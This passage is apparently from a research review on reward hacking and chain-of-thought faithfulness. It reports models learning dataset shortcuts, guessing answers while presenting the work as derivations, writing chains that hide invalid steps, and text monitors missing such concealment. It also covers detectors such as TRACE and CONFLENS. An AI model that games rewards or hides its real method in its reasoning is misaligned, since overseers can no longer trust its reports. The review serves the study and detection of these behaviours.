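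Outcome rewards had a different effect when Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model on difficult mathematics and coding problems with no planted exploit. The model then mentioned hints more often. The rate rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad exam, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, before levelling off at 28% and 20% respectively. Rewarding correct answers on hard problems seems to have made the chains somewhat more informative, unlike rewarding an easy exploit, which the chains almost never mentioned.

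### Five options and no planted hint

Researchers deliberately added the shortcuts to all of these environments, and most of the shortcuts gave the answer away completely. The experiments show that large models can learn a shortcut and leave it out of their reasoning, but not how often this happens with the weaker regularities that datasets contain by accident.

Wang, Pham and colleagues looked for a naturally occurring shortcut in AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test. A question might give several rules about who can sit next to whom, then ask which of five seating plans is possible. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 of these questions with an outcome reward. They describe the small number of options as the shortcut, because a model can earn the reward by picking the right letter without sound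 reasoning.

Accuracy on the training questions rose sharply, while accuracy on the test questions hardly changed, from 45.6% at an intermediate point to 44.3% after further training. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, their term for earning the reward without doing the intended task. But the test set has only 230 questions, so the drop is three answers and could easily be chance.

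GPT-5 also judged whether the written reasoning was sound. By step 30, near the end of training, 78.3% of responses were labelled as reward hacking. The judge was instructed to fail a chain for a single missed case or unjustified leap, so an honest attempt with one mistake would get the same label as a guess. Such a chain might still be faithful, if the model did reason badly and happened to reach the right answer.

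Blind guessing can't explain a share that high. Suppose that 78.3% of the correct test answers were guesses. The model would then have worked out only about 10% of the questions, and to reach 44.3% overall it would have had to guess right on about 38% of the rest. Blind guessing among five options succeeds 20% of the time. Many of the supposed guesses must have had some basis, such as ruling out two or three options, doing part of the calculation internally or following a pattern in the answers. The judge may also have rejected some chains that were good enough. (The calculation is only approximate, because the researchers measured the 78.3% on a larger set that included the test questions.)

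The most interesting explanation would be a pattern in the answers. Wang, Pham and colleagues mention that a model could always choose the most common letter in the training data, but they don't report how common that letter was. According to their settings, the model went through the training questions only once, so it had little chance to memorise individual answers. If its accuracy on the training questions rose while test accuracy stayed flat, it may have learned something that many training questions shared and the test questions lacked. Counting how often each letter is the correct answer in each set would be an easy first check.

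The researchers' next experiment gives better evidence that unsound chains do harm. They returned to the intermediate model, collected its correct responses and trained it further on some of them. Training on a random selection brought test accuracy to 48.3%, and training on a selection that excluded suspected reward hacking brought it to 53.5%. The difference is 12 correct answers, but with 230 questions even that might not hold up in a repeat.

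Wang, Joshi and colleagues similarly report that their models seemed to rely less on the chain of thought when trained on multiple-choice questions, or on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They suspect the models were guessing among the candidate answers, but they give no figures.

### Stories that simple rules can answer

Simple rules provide much clearer evidence of the shortcut in theory-of-mind datasets. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a typical test, one character leaves a room, another moves an object, and the question is where the first character thinks the object is.

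Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained a model on a dataset called Hi-ToM and became suspicious when it did better on the harder questions. It scored about 89.5% on questions with one or two layers of belief and more than 95% on those with three or four, such as where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. They then found that the correct answer to 99% of the three- and four-layer questions is where the object was when the outermost character, here Nathan, left the scene.

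In its chain of thought for such a question, the model listed the story's events and noted that Jack was still in the room when someone moved the beans to a red envelope. From this it concluded that Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are in the red envelope. The chain did not address what Emma or Nathan had seen.

To look for other shortcuts, the researchers showed a language model a sample of questions with their answers and asked it to suggest simple rules. They turned each rule into a short program and tested it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, predicted the correct answer. Four of the eight datasets failed this audit: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM.

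Nobody seems to have planted these shortcuts. In FANToM, whenever one of two options includes the words "does not provide", the other option is correct. In ExploreToM, two rules answer 87% of the questions:

- If the question asks about a room, name the only room in the story or the one it emphasises most. This covers 58% of the questions and is right on 98% of them.
- If the question asks about a container, name the last one mentioned. This covers the other 42% and is right on 72% of them.

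A further rule, which names the first container when the question asks about the beginning of the story, brings the total to 91%.

Some of these rules are valid reasoning. If a story has only one room, that room is the right answer, and if the question asks where the object was at the beginning, the first container is. As with multiplying by 0, a model that uses such a rule has not misunderstood the question. But the rules show that most of ExploreToM can be answered without thinking about anyone's beliefs, so a high score on it is weak evidence of theory of mind. The last-container rule is not valid, because it fails whenever a character has missed the final move.

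Zhong, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM in three ways: supervised training on the correct answers alone, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward and written reasoning before the answer, and the same reinforcement learning without the written reasoning. They don't report the size of the ExploreToM training set. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent, with OpenToM, which passed the audit, for comparison.

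| Training method | Trained and tested on ExploreToM | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on Hi-ToM | Trained and tested on OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.0 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 95.8 | 34.2 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 96.1 | 34.0 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 | 89.1 |

On ExploreToM, all three methods did slightly better than the simple rules, and writing out the reasoning did not help. Accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by more than 8 points with every method. The smaller model showed the same pattern. With written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 93.2% on ExploreToM and fell from 38.5% to 31.3% on Hi-ToM.

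Performance on Hi-ToM fell after training, and Zhong, Lai and colleagues conclude that training on shortcuts damages generalisation. But Hi-ToM is a poor test of reasoning, since a different shortcut gives the right answer to 95% of its questions. A model that had learned to name the last container would do badly there because the two datasets reward different rules. The result shows that the training did not carry over to Hi-ToM, but not how much reasoning ability the model lost.

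### More "faithful" and less logical

The researchers also had language models rate the written reasoning out of 10. After training on ExploreToM, its logical consistency score fell from 4.5 to 1.0, while its "faithfulness" score rose from 3.2 to 9.8.

The two scores can move in opposite directions because the judges used "faithfulness" to mean that the chain stays true to the story and invents no events. The chain "The banana was last in the cupboard, so the answer is the cupboard" would score high on faithfulness because everything in it comes from the story, but low on logic because it contains no reasoning about what any character believes. Zhong, Lai and colleagues similarly explain that a model relying on a shortcut needs only a few words to reach its answer, so it doesn't have to make anything up.

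Neither score measures whether the chain reflects the computation behind the answer. If the model chose its answer by picking the last container, the chain about the banana would describe its method accurately. If it used some other cue, the chain would be unfaithful but could still score 9.8. The judges saw only the text, so they couldn't distinguish the two cases.

### Training on stories that passed the audit

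To remove the shortcuts, the researchers replaced ExploreToM with the four datasets that had passed the audit. OpenToM consists of stories like those above, but its roughly 2,800 training questions also cover characters' attitudes. ToMATO has about 2,500 training questions based on conversations, and the other two datasets combine text with video.

Written reasoning clearly improved scores on these datasets. With reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 10.4 points higher on OpenToM when it wrote its reasoning than when it gave only the answer, and the smaller model scored 22.9 points higher. On ToMATO, the larger model gained only 2.9 points. The judges' scores for logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3 on OpenToM, but had fallen on ExploreToM. The "faithfulness" scores rose to more than 9 on both datasets, so they did not help detect the shortcut.

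With written reasoning, training on OpenToM also improved the model's accuracy on other datasets, from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO and by 9 points to 71.0% on ExploreToM. After supervised training on the same questions, its accuracy fell to 56.8% on ToMATO and barely changed on ExploreToM.

To check what the chains contained, the researchers removed the final answer from each one and gave the rest to the original, untrained model. Its accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The chains therefore held useful information, but many may have stated the conclusion just before the final answer. The test also doesn't show whether the trained model had used the chains, because a different model was given them.

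In a more direct test, GPT-5 rewrote a few words in each story, such as changing "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. The model trained with written reasoning fell from 89.1% to 81.2% on the rewritten OpenToM stories, while the supervised model fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. The first model therefore relied more on the facts that decide the answer, although it could have done so without using its written reasoning.

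The contrast between ExploreToM and OpenToM is suggestive, but the two datasets differ in their stories and question types as well as their shortcuts. A cleaner experiment would keep the ExploreToM stories and balance the questions so that the simple rules no longer work. The four remaining datasets may also contain shortcuts, as Zhong, Lai and colleagues acknowledge. Their audit would have passed a dataset in which a rule beat the baseline by 15 points.

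## How much do guessable answers distort tests of recent models?

A test that checks only the final answer gives full marks for a lucky guess, just as an outcome reward does. On ExploreToM, a few simple rules were enough to find most of the answers. Such rules rarely work on hard science problems, but a model can still try numbers until one fits, or recall a plausible formula and check it on a few cases. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, and estimate how much it adds to the scores of eleven recent models.

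### What counts as a hack

A solution is a hack if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem tests. Ren and colleagues apply three criteria:

- The shortcut replaces an essential step. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- The shortcut avoids the ability that the problem tests. A valid method that differs from the reference solution is fine.
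- The reasoning does not establish the answer. It shows only that the answer fits some of the conditions, and leaves other candidates open.

In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It took thallium sulfate from memory and confirmed the 81%. This is a hack because it never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). In a similar problem, a model also tested a candidate, iron, but its solution is clean because it first derived an equation for the mass of the metal and then used it to exclude the alternatives.

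The researchers had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts called 35.2% of them hacks. The researchers deliberately included many solutions that an early automatic judge had flagged, so this figure does not estimate how common hacks are. Only one expert labelled each solution, so we don't know how often two experts would agree.

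The final judge is a majority vote of the same three models. When one of the three wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and they must agree.

### How much the scores change

The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to common textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions. Part of this rise comes from the choice of models, since the two higher figures include weak ones such as GPT-4.1. With only the strongest current version from each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. These percentages include wrong answers, though a hack by definition ends in a correct one.

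To measure the effect on scores, Ren and colleagues use derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA), the share of problems that a model answers correctly without the judge flagging the answer. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the competition and HLE problems correctly. The judge flagged 21.0% of those correct answers, which leaves a DAA of 38.0%. The table gives the percentages for all eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged as hacks | DAA |
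|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

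The adjustment removes between 4 and 11 percentage points from each score. The largest proportional loss is 44.1%, but that model has very few correct answers, so it loses only 4 points. GPT-5.5 loses 10 points and falls from first place to third. But with roughly 320 problems per model, the gap between it and Kimi K3 could be due to chance.

Gemini's 8.2% may be too low, because a solution was flagged only if both of its two judges agreed, which is harder to reach than two votes out of three. The same rule favours GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. But a single outside judge flagged only 13.4% of Gemini's solutions to a smaller set of problems, so the voting rule is probably not the main reason for Gemini's low rate.

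The study did not test newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Their results can't be inferred from the trend across versions, because the share of flagged solutions fell with each new GPT and Gemini version tested but rose from 20.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

### What makes a problem easy to guess

Difficulty does not fully explain how often models take shortcuts. The rate was 42% on HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% on PHYBench, a set of physics problems that are also among the hardest. Ren and colleagues suggest that the type of answer matters too, because a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula. They describe this as a pattern and do not claim to have proven that it causes the difference.

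The type of shortcut also depends on the subject. In chemistry, 60% of hacks involved recalling an answer and then checking it, as with the thallium salt. In mathematics, about a quarter of hacks used numerical search, enumeration or extending a pattern from a few cases, which were rare in other subjects. In physics, about two thirds of hacks were guessed formulas. Most of these guesses were wrong, at least for the three strongest models examined, so guessing barely raised those models' physics scores.

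Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they could not solve a problem, but stronger models guessed better. GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a correct answer about 7% of the time. The published figures imply a rate of about 43% for Claude Opus 4.7, roughly the same as for its clean solutions. Guessing the answers to HLE questions that well requires considerable knowledge of the subject, so these questions have no simple guessing baseline.

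### How reliable is the judge?

The judge agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, while calling every solution clean would have reached 65%. It found 63 of the 103 hacks the experts had marked, or 61%, and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, or 17%. (These counts cover 293 of the 300 solutions.)

Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds because the judge missed more hacks than it falsely reported. But whether it does so depends on how common hacks are. About a third of the solutions in their sample were hacks. If only 10% were, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 21% of solutions as hacks.

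The true error rates probably vary, since the judge flagged only 2.2% of textbook solutions. When the researchers adjusted an earlier judge's estimates for its errors, the estimates for the three strongest models rose, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. Undercounting is therefore likely on hard problems, but nobody has shown it for the final judge or for each model.

A more basic disagreement is about when search is a legitimate method. In Ren and colleagues' main example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby and multiplied sequences of them until one gave the right number. The researchers call this a hack, partly because the check showed only that the candidate had the right product. However, a whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, so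 any six primes with that product must be the answer, and the check is enough under the third criterion.

The standard prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer, not for a proof or a particular method. This solution should count if the goal is to test whether a model can find the six primes, and DAA would then be too low. Leaving it out might be reasonable if the goal is to test whether the model can do number theory. The judges also differed in strictness. On the same 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, while Claude and Gemini each flagged about 26%.

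### A guess stated openly is not unfaithful

In one of the solutions, a model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed", then proposed an answer and checked it. The chain is faithful on that point, because it shows that the model guessed. The solution still counts as a hack, because the judge's instructions count skipping required work as a hack even when the model does it openly.

Another model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1867. The expert found this by doing the arithmetic, while an early version of the judge accepted the claim. A reader of this chain would also have believed that the model had done the check.

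DAA treats both solutions the same way, and Ren and colleagues do not report how many hacks were open and how many were concealed. Their rates therefore measure how often a correct answer lacks a proper derivation, not how often the chain misleads. The early judge tended to miss hacks that looked like derivations. If the final judge does too, it undercounts concealed guesses most.

### Telling models not to guess

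Ren and colleagues also tried four instructions against guessing. The strictest required the model to name its method in advance, use only that method, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and give up on the problem if any key step was a guess. The introduction reports the result for a "challenging mathematics subset", but the detailed results contain different figures. The table shows both sets of figures, in per cent, from the standard prompt to the strictest instruction.

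| Problems | Accuracy | DAA | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics subset, from the introduction | 50.6 → 37.3 | 41.2 → 35.2 | 0 → 27.3 |
| Mathematics, from the detailed results | 52.8 → 44.0 | 41.8 → 40.6 | 0 → 27.7 |
| All three subjects, from the detailed results | 41.5 → 33.3 | 34.7 → 31.3 | 0 → 22.5 |

The researchers argue that if the models could have derived the answers they guessed, DAA would have risen once guessing was ruled out. A milder instruction raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2% on competition mathematics. On the hardest problems, DAA stayed about level, which suggests that the models could not derive the answers they had guessed.

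Some of the lost score had not come from guessing, however. In the introduction's figures, the fall in DAA is 45% as large as the fall in accuracy, compared with 14% in the detailed mathematics results. In physics, where there was little guessing to remove, DAA fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, so the models were giving up on problems they could solve. One of the milder instructions, which explicitly allowed a search if it was exhaustive, avoided most of this loss. Across all subjects, it lowered accuracy to 39.8% and left DAA at 35.1%.

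An instruction like this also reveals what the judge penalises. A model could then present its guess as a derivation, and a judge that misses concealed guesses would mark the solution as clean. The option to give up gives the model less reason to do this, but only expert labels on the new solutions could show how often it happened.

### Unacknowledged gaps in correct Putnam solutions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked only for concealed shortcuts. They started with 326 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and kept the 215 whose answers are not easy to guess. They had another model check each model's correct solutions for steps that were obviously invalid, helped to reach the answer and were never acknowledged as invalid. The researchers reviewed every flagged solution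 themselves.

They confirmed such a step in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions (18.8%). With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before responding, they confirmed one in 5 of 114 (4.4%). The rates were 3.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.2% for the reasoning model R1. The published rates for the two Qwen models seem to have swapped denominators; the counts imply about 24% for Qwen 72B and 1% for the reasoning model QwQ 32B. All six models are from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for the models Ren and colleagues tested.

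As with the AR-LSAT chains, an invalid step does not prove unfaithfulness. One problem asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole numbers a, b and c that can be the sides of a triangle. Claude gave the infinite sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … the value −2, although it grows without limit, and still reached the correct answer, 17/21. These errors can cancel out. If Claude treated the other infinite sums the same way and subtracted the combinations that cannot form a triangle, it would get −1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84, which is exactly 17/21, so the answer may have come from the written calculation.

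A model may also give a correct answer after bad reasoning because it has memorized the answer, in which case the reasoning it writes first can be anything. To test this, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten problems from the December 2024 Putnam competition, which was held after the model's stated training cutoff in November. The automatic check flagged 17 cases, and the researchers confirmed 14 of them.

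One of these problems asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude showed that n = 1 works, tried one set of values for n = 2, then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out everything larger. Its answer, only n = 1, is correct, but anyone might guess it after trying a few small numbers.

The test suggests that memorised answers are not the whole cause, though Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some leakage is still possible. It doesn't show how much memorisation contributed on the older problems. The rate is also unclear, because they report 91 correct solutions, but five attempts at each of ten problems could produce at most 50.

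In a further test, Claude tried each of the 13 older problems twice more. Of these 26 solutions, 17 contained an unacknowledged shortcut, and only 5 of the 17 were correct, compared with 8 of the other 9. A study of only correct solutions would therefore miss most of these shortcuts.

The same researchers found concealed defaults on much easier questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed yes/no questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. GPT-4o-mini systematically favoured the same answer to both questions in 13.5% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget did so in 0.04%. In their chains of thought, the models often changed the facts or the argument to fit the answer. The different wording may also have led them to recall different facts, but in some pairs only the argument changed.

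### Answering without the question

Models can guess an answer from the options alone, much as they could from the hypotheses alone in early language-inference datasets, but Ren and colleagues don't count eliminating options as a hack. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from three multiple-choice tests. The models beat the most-common-answer baseline in 11 of 12 cases. LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

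To test for memorisation, the researchers restored the question but left the options blank, or made all four identical. A model that had memorised the correct letter could still have given it, but accuracy stayed close to the baseline.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with models that write out their reasoning. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 235B, two Command models and three versions of Gemini 2.5. GPT-5, the newest, scored 55.7% on the school-science test ARC without seeing the questions, compared with about 25% for blind guessing. Written reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was hidden, and in at least 25 when it was shown.

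The researchers read 180 of the chains written for ARC and found that some relied on superficial cues. Given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This was the correct answer to the question, which asked what best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

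More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred what the question might have been. When a model inferred a question and answered correctly, the inferred question matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Chains of thought that cited superficial cues were less likely to be correct.

GPT-5's 55.7% means that a score of 60% on ARC would be weak evidence that a model had used the questions. The figure isn't the share of GPT-5's normal score that comes from guessing, because the model could have worked out many of the same answers from the question. It also isn't a guessing baseline in the strict sense, because the "rule" is a large model that knows a lot of science.

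These chains mostly show open guessing. The prompt withheld the question and told the models to use "any strategy necessary", so they had no incentive to hide that they were guessing. Balepur and colleagues also planted cues, such as the option "banana" in a list of scientific purposes. The three models tested always mentioned the cue or changed their answer, though the cues were easy to spot.

*MIRAGE* (2026) describes the opposite behaviour in tests with images. When the researchers left out the image, models often described one that supported their chosen answer, and did not mention the cues they had used. These descriptions looked no different from those the models wrote when they had the image. Naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns or seen some of its questions.

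Removing the questions one model can guess can still leave some that a stronger model can guess. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found this in legal multiple-choice tests after the researchers removed every question one model could answer from the options alone. They did not find this problem in the four-option questions of LEXam, a collection of law exams, and they attribute this to how its authors wrote the options.

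## How can one tell which correct answers came from a shortcut?

A judge that reads only the text, like the one Ren and colleagues used on science problems, can miss a guess written up as a derivation. If researchers know what the shortcut is, they can remove it and see whether the model still answers correctly.

### Taking the shortcut away

Wang, Joshi and colleagues used this counterfactual test on models they had trained on problems that were each numbered with the correct answer. When a model answered correctly with the right number in front of the problem, they asked again with a wrong number. If the model then failed, they labelled its first response a hack. They regard a wrong number as a stricter test than no number. For some other models, trained with a faulty answer checker that accepted any negative number, they ran the original response through a proper checker.

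The label is sometimes wrong because the rerun is a new attempt. If a model ignores the number and solves a problem 70% of the time, 30% of its correct answers will fail the rerun by chance and be mislabeled as hacks. Several reruns per problem would reduce this error. A wrong number can also distract a model that would have succeeded without any number.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, remove the hint instead, but the result can be hard to interpret. In one of their examples, 70 of the 93 students in a class take mathematics, 54 take a language, and everyone takes at least one. The question is how many take only mathematics. When the problem was numbered 39, which is also the answer, a trained model calculated that 70 + 54 − 93 = 31 students take both, then subtracted 31 from 70. Without the number, it derived 39 in the same way but then switched its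 answer to 28, citing "the options typically provided in such problems". The first response therefore counts as a shortcut, even though its derivation is complete and correct.

The test also says nothing about concealment. A response that openly credits the problem number gets the same label as one that hides it.

The larger limitation is that the test requires knowing which shortcut to remove. Nobody could have run it on ExploreToM before discovering that the last container mentioned is usually the answer. Other shortcuts, like the five options of an AR-LSAT question, are part of the task, so removing them would change it. Several detectors are meant to work without knowing the shortcut in advance, but researchers still mostly use the counterfactual label to score them.

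### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose a detector, TRACE, based on the assumption that using a shortcut takes less work than solving the problem. If so, a model that uses a shortcut should be able to give the rewarded answer after writing only a little of its reasoning. TRACE scores a single response by cutting its reasoning short, a method Lanham and colleagues had used to measure how much a model relies on its reasoning across a dataset.

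The procedure cuts the chain of thought at several lengths, adds a marker that ends the reasoning, and makes the model answer immediately. On math problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and averaged their rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve that plots average reward against the fraction of the chain kept. Here are two invented responses, each cut at five points.

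| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the problem number | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Works the problem out | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.325 |

If straight lines connect the points, each quarter of the chain adds 0.25 times the average of the values at its two ends to the score. The top row's score is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) = 0.90. The threshold is the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when the researchers assume it was not yet hacking. If that average were 0.40, TRACE would flag the first response and pass the second.

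Wang, Joshi and colleagues report F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged responses that are hacks and recall R is the share of hacks that the detector flags. In one test, a trained Qwen2.5-3B model answered problems with and without the shortcut. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for Qwen2.5-72B reading the chains of thought. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter text monitor scored less than 0.1. When only a quarter of the training problems had numbers, TRACE still exceeded 0.8 on mathematics.

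These comparisons somewhat favor TRACE because the non-hacking group included correct answers to problems with no planted number. Part of the task was therefore to distinguish prompts that contained the answer from prompts that didn't. The faulty checker provides more convincing evidence for TRACE. Some models in that setting reasoned normally and added a minus sign at the end, so a text monitor had little to detect. When forced to answer early, these models also gave negative answers, so TRACE gave them high scores.

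The researchers also tried to find a shortcut without knowing what it was. They split the responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the planted numbers, which it failed to do when a text monitor had sorted the responses. But the researchers had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts". The experiment therefore shows that TRACE sorted the responses well, but it doesn't show that the method can reveal a shortcut nobody suspects.

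### Comparing early answers with the model's own

TRACE needs a program that can check answers. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each forced answer with the model's own final answer. The method cuts the chain every 30 tokens and samples five answers at each cut. The latency is the fraction of the chain completed when at least four of the five answers first match the final answer.

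In one experiment, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-3B answered the first 50 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It saw each problem once as normal and once with "Hint: the answer is" and the correct number added. The median latency, meaning how far into the chain the model committed to its answer, was 73% without the hint and 3% with it. Latency separated hinted from unhinted responses with an AUROC of 0.878, and the model committed later without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. Changing the required match rate to anything from 50% to 100% made almost no difference.

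The average share of early answers that did not match the final one did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.904. The researchers' original idea, that honest reasoning would visibly move away from the final answer and then return to it, failed with an AUROC of 0.520, where 0.5 is chance.

The pairs hold the problem constant, which is a real strength, but "hinted" means only that the prompt contained a hint, whether or not the model used it. In 40 pairs, the model answered correctly both with and without the hint. Under the counterfactual test, those hinted responses would count as honest, because the answer stayed correct when the hint was removed. Yet the detector separated these pairs best, with an AUROC of 0.931. The hint also stayed in the prompt at every cut, so the model could read the answer there. Shen and colleagues accept that early commitment shows only that the answer was available,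 and treat it as a reason for closer inspection rather than proof.

### Confidence that rises too early

Sampling several answers at every cut is slow. CONFLENS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, reads the model's confidence directly from its probabilities. After each reasoning step, it adds a marker that opens the answer and looks at the probability pᵢ of every possible next token i:

confidence = Σᵢ pᵢ × log pᵢ

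Confidence is the negative of the entropy, which measures how spread out the token probabilities are. If four tokens are equally likely, confidence is about −1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, it is about −0.33, and complete certainty gives 0. The detector's score is the area under the confidence curve. The score does not require a correct answer, and confidence can rise even if the model does not commit to the rewarded answer.

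The researchers tested three small models on Big-Math and on CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do. The shortcuts were the Stanford professor hint, the answer or solution placed at the start of the prompt, and a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any solution containing a "2" in programming. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reading the text | TRACE | CONFLENS |
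|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, answer at the start | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Programs, professor | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Programs, solution at the start | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Programs, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

CONFLENS roughly matches TRACE on mathematics, beats it on programs, and runs 11 to 18 times faster. The professor hint is the hardest to detect, perhaps because training never rewarded the models for following it.

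Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds for TRACE and CONFLENS that gave the best F1 on labelled validation data, so these scores depend on someone having already found the shortcut. The text monitor was at a disadvantage because its published prompt includes the response but not the question, requires a one-word verdict and counts "unclear" as a shortcut. A recent model that also sees the question might do much better.

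The method also uses only the first token of the answer. A model may assign high probability to the first token of a program's output without being able to predict how the output ends, which may be one reason detection was worse on programs.

Other measures of confidence were less reliable. The probability of the correct answer detected shortcuts very well when the prompt contained that answer (AUROC 0.947 on mathematics), but its AUROC fell to 0.100 with the faulty checker, where the rewarded answers were often wrong. When asked whether its reasoning would lead to a correct answer, the model usually expressed less confidence on shortcut responses than on honest ones.

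### Easy questions also get early answers

TRACE, self-commitment latency and CONFLENS all treat an early answer as a sign of a shortcut. But a model can also answer early because the question is easy. If it can multiply 12 by 3 without writing anything, its rewards at the five cuts might be 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, for a TRACE score of 0.975. That is higher than the score of the invented response that copied the problem number.

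Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found this pattern without planting any shortcut. They forced early answers from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and used another model to identify when the text first revealed an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam that mostly tests recall, the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, the forced answers began near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. Larger models also reached their answers earlier than smaller ones on the same MMLU questions. Both tests have four options, so some early answers may have been guesses, but the difference in results between the tests fits well with their difference in difficulty.

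Lanham and colleagues (2023) had seen something similar with addition problems of 2 to 16 numbers, in that models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning when there were fewer numbers to add. Ordinary reasoning also often contains redundant text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) could cut up to 55% of the chain once the model had settled on its answer, with almost no loss of performance.

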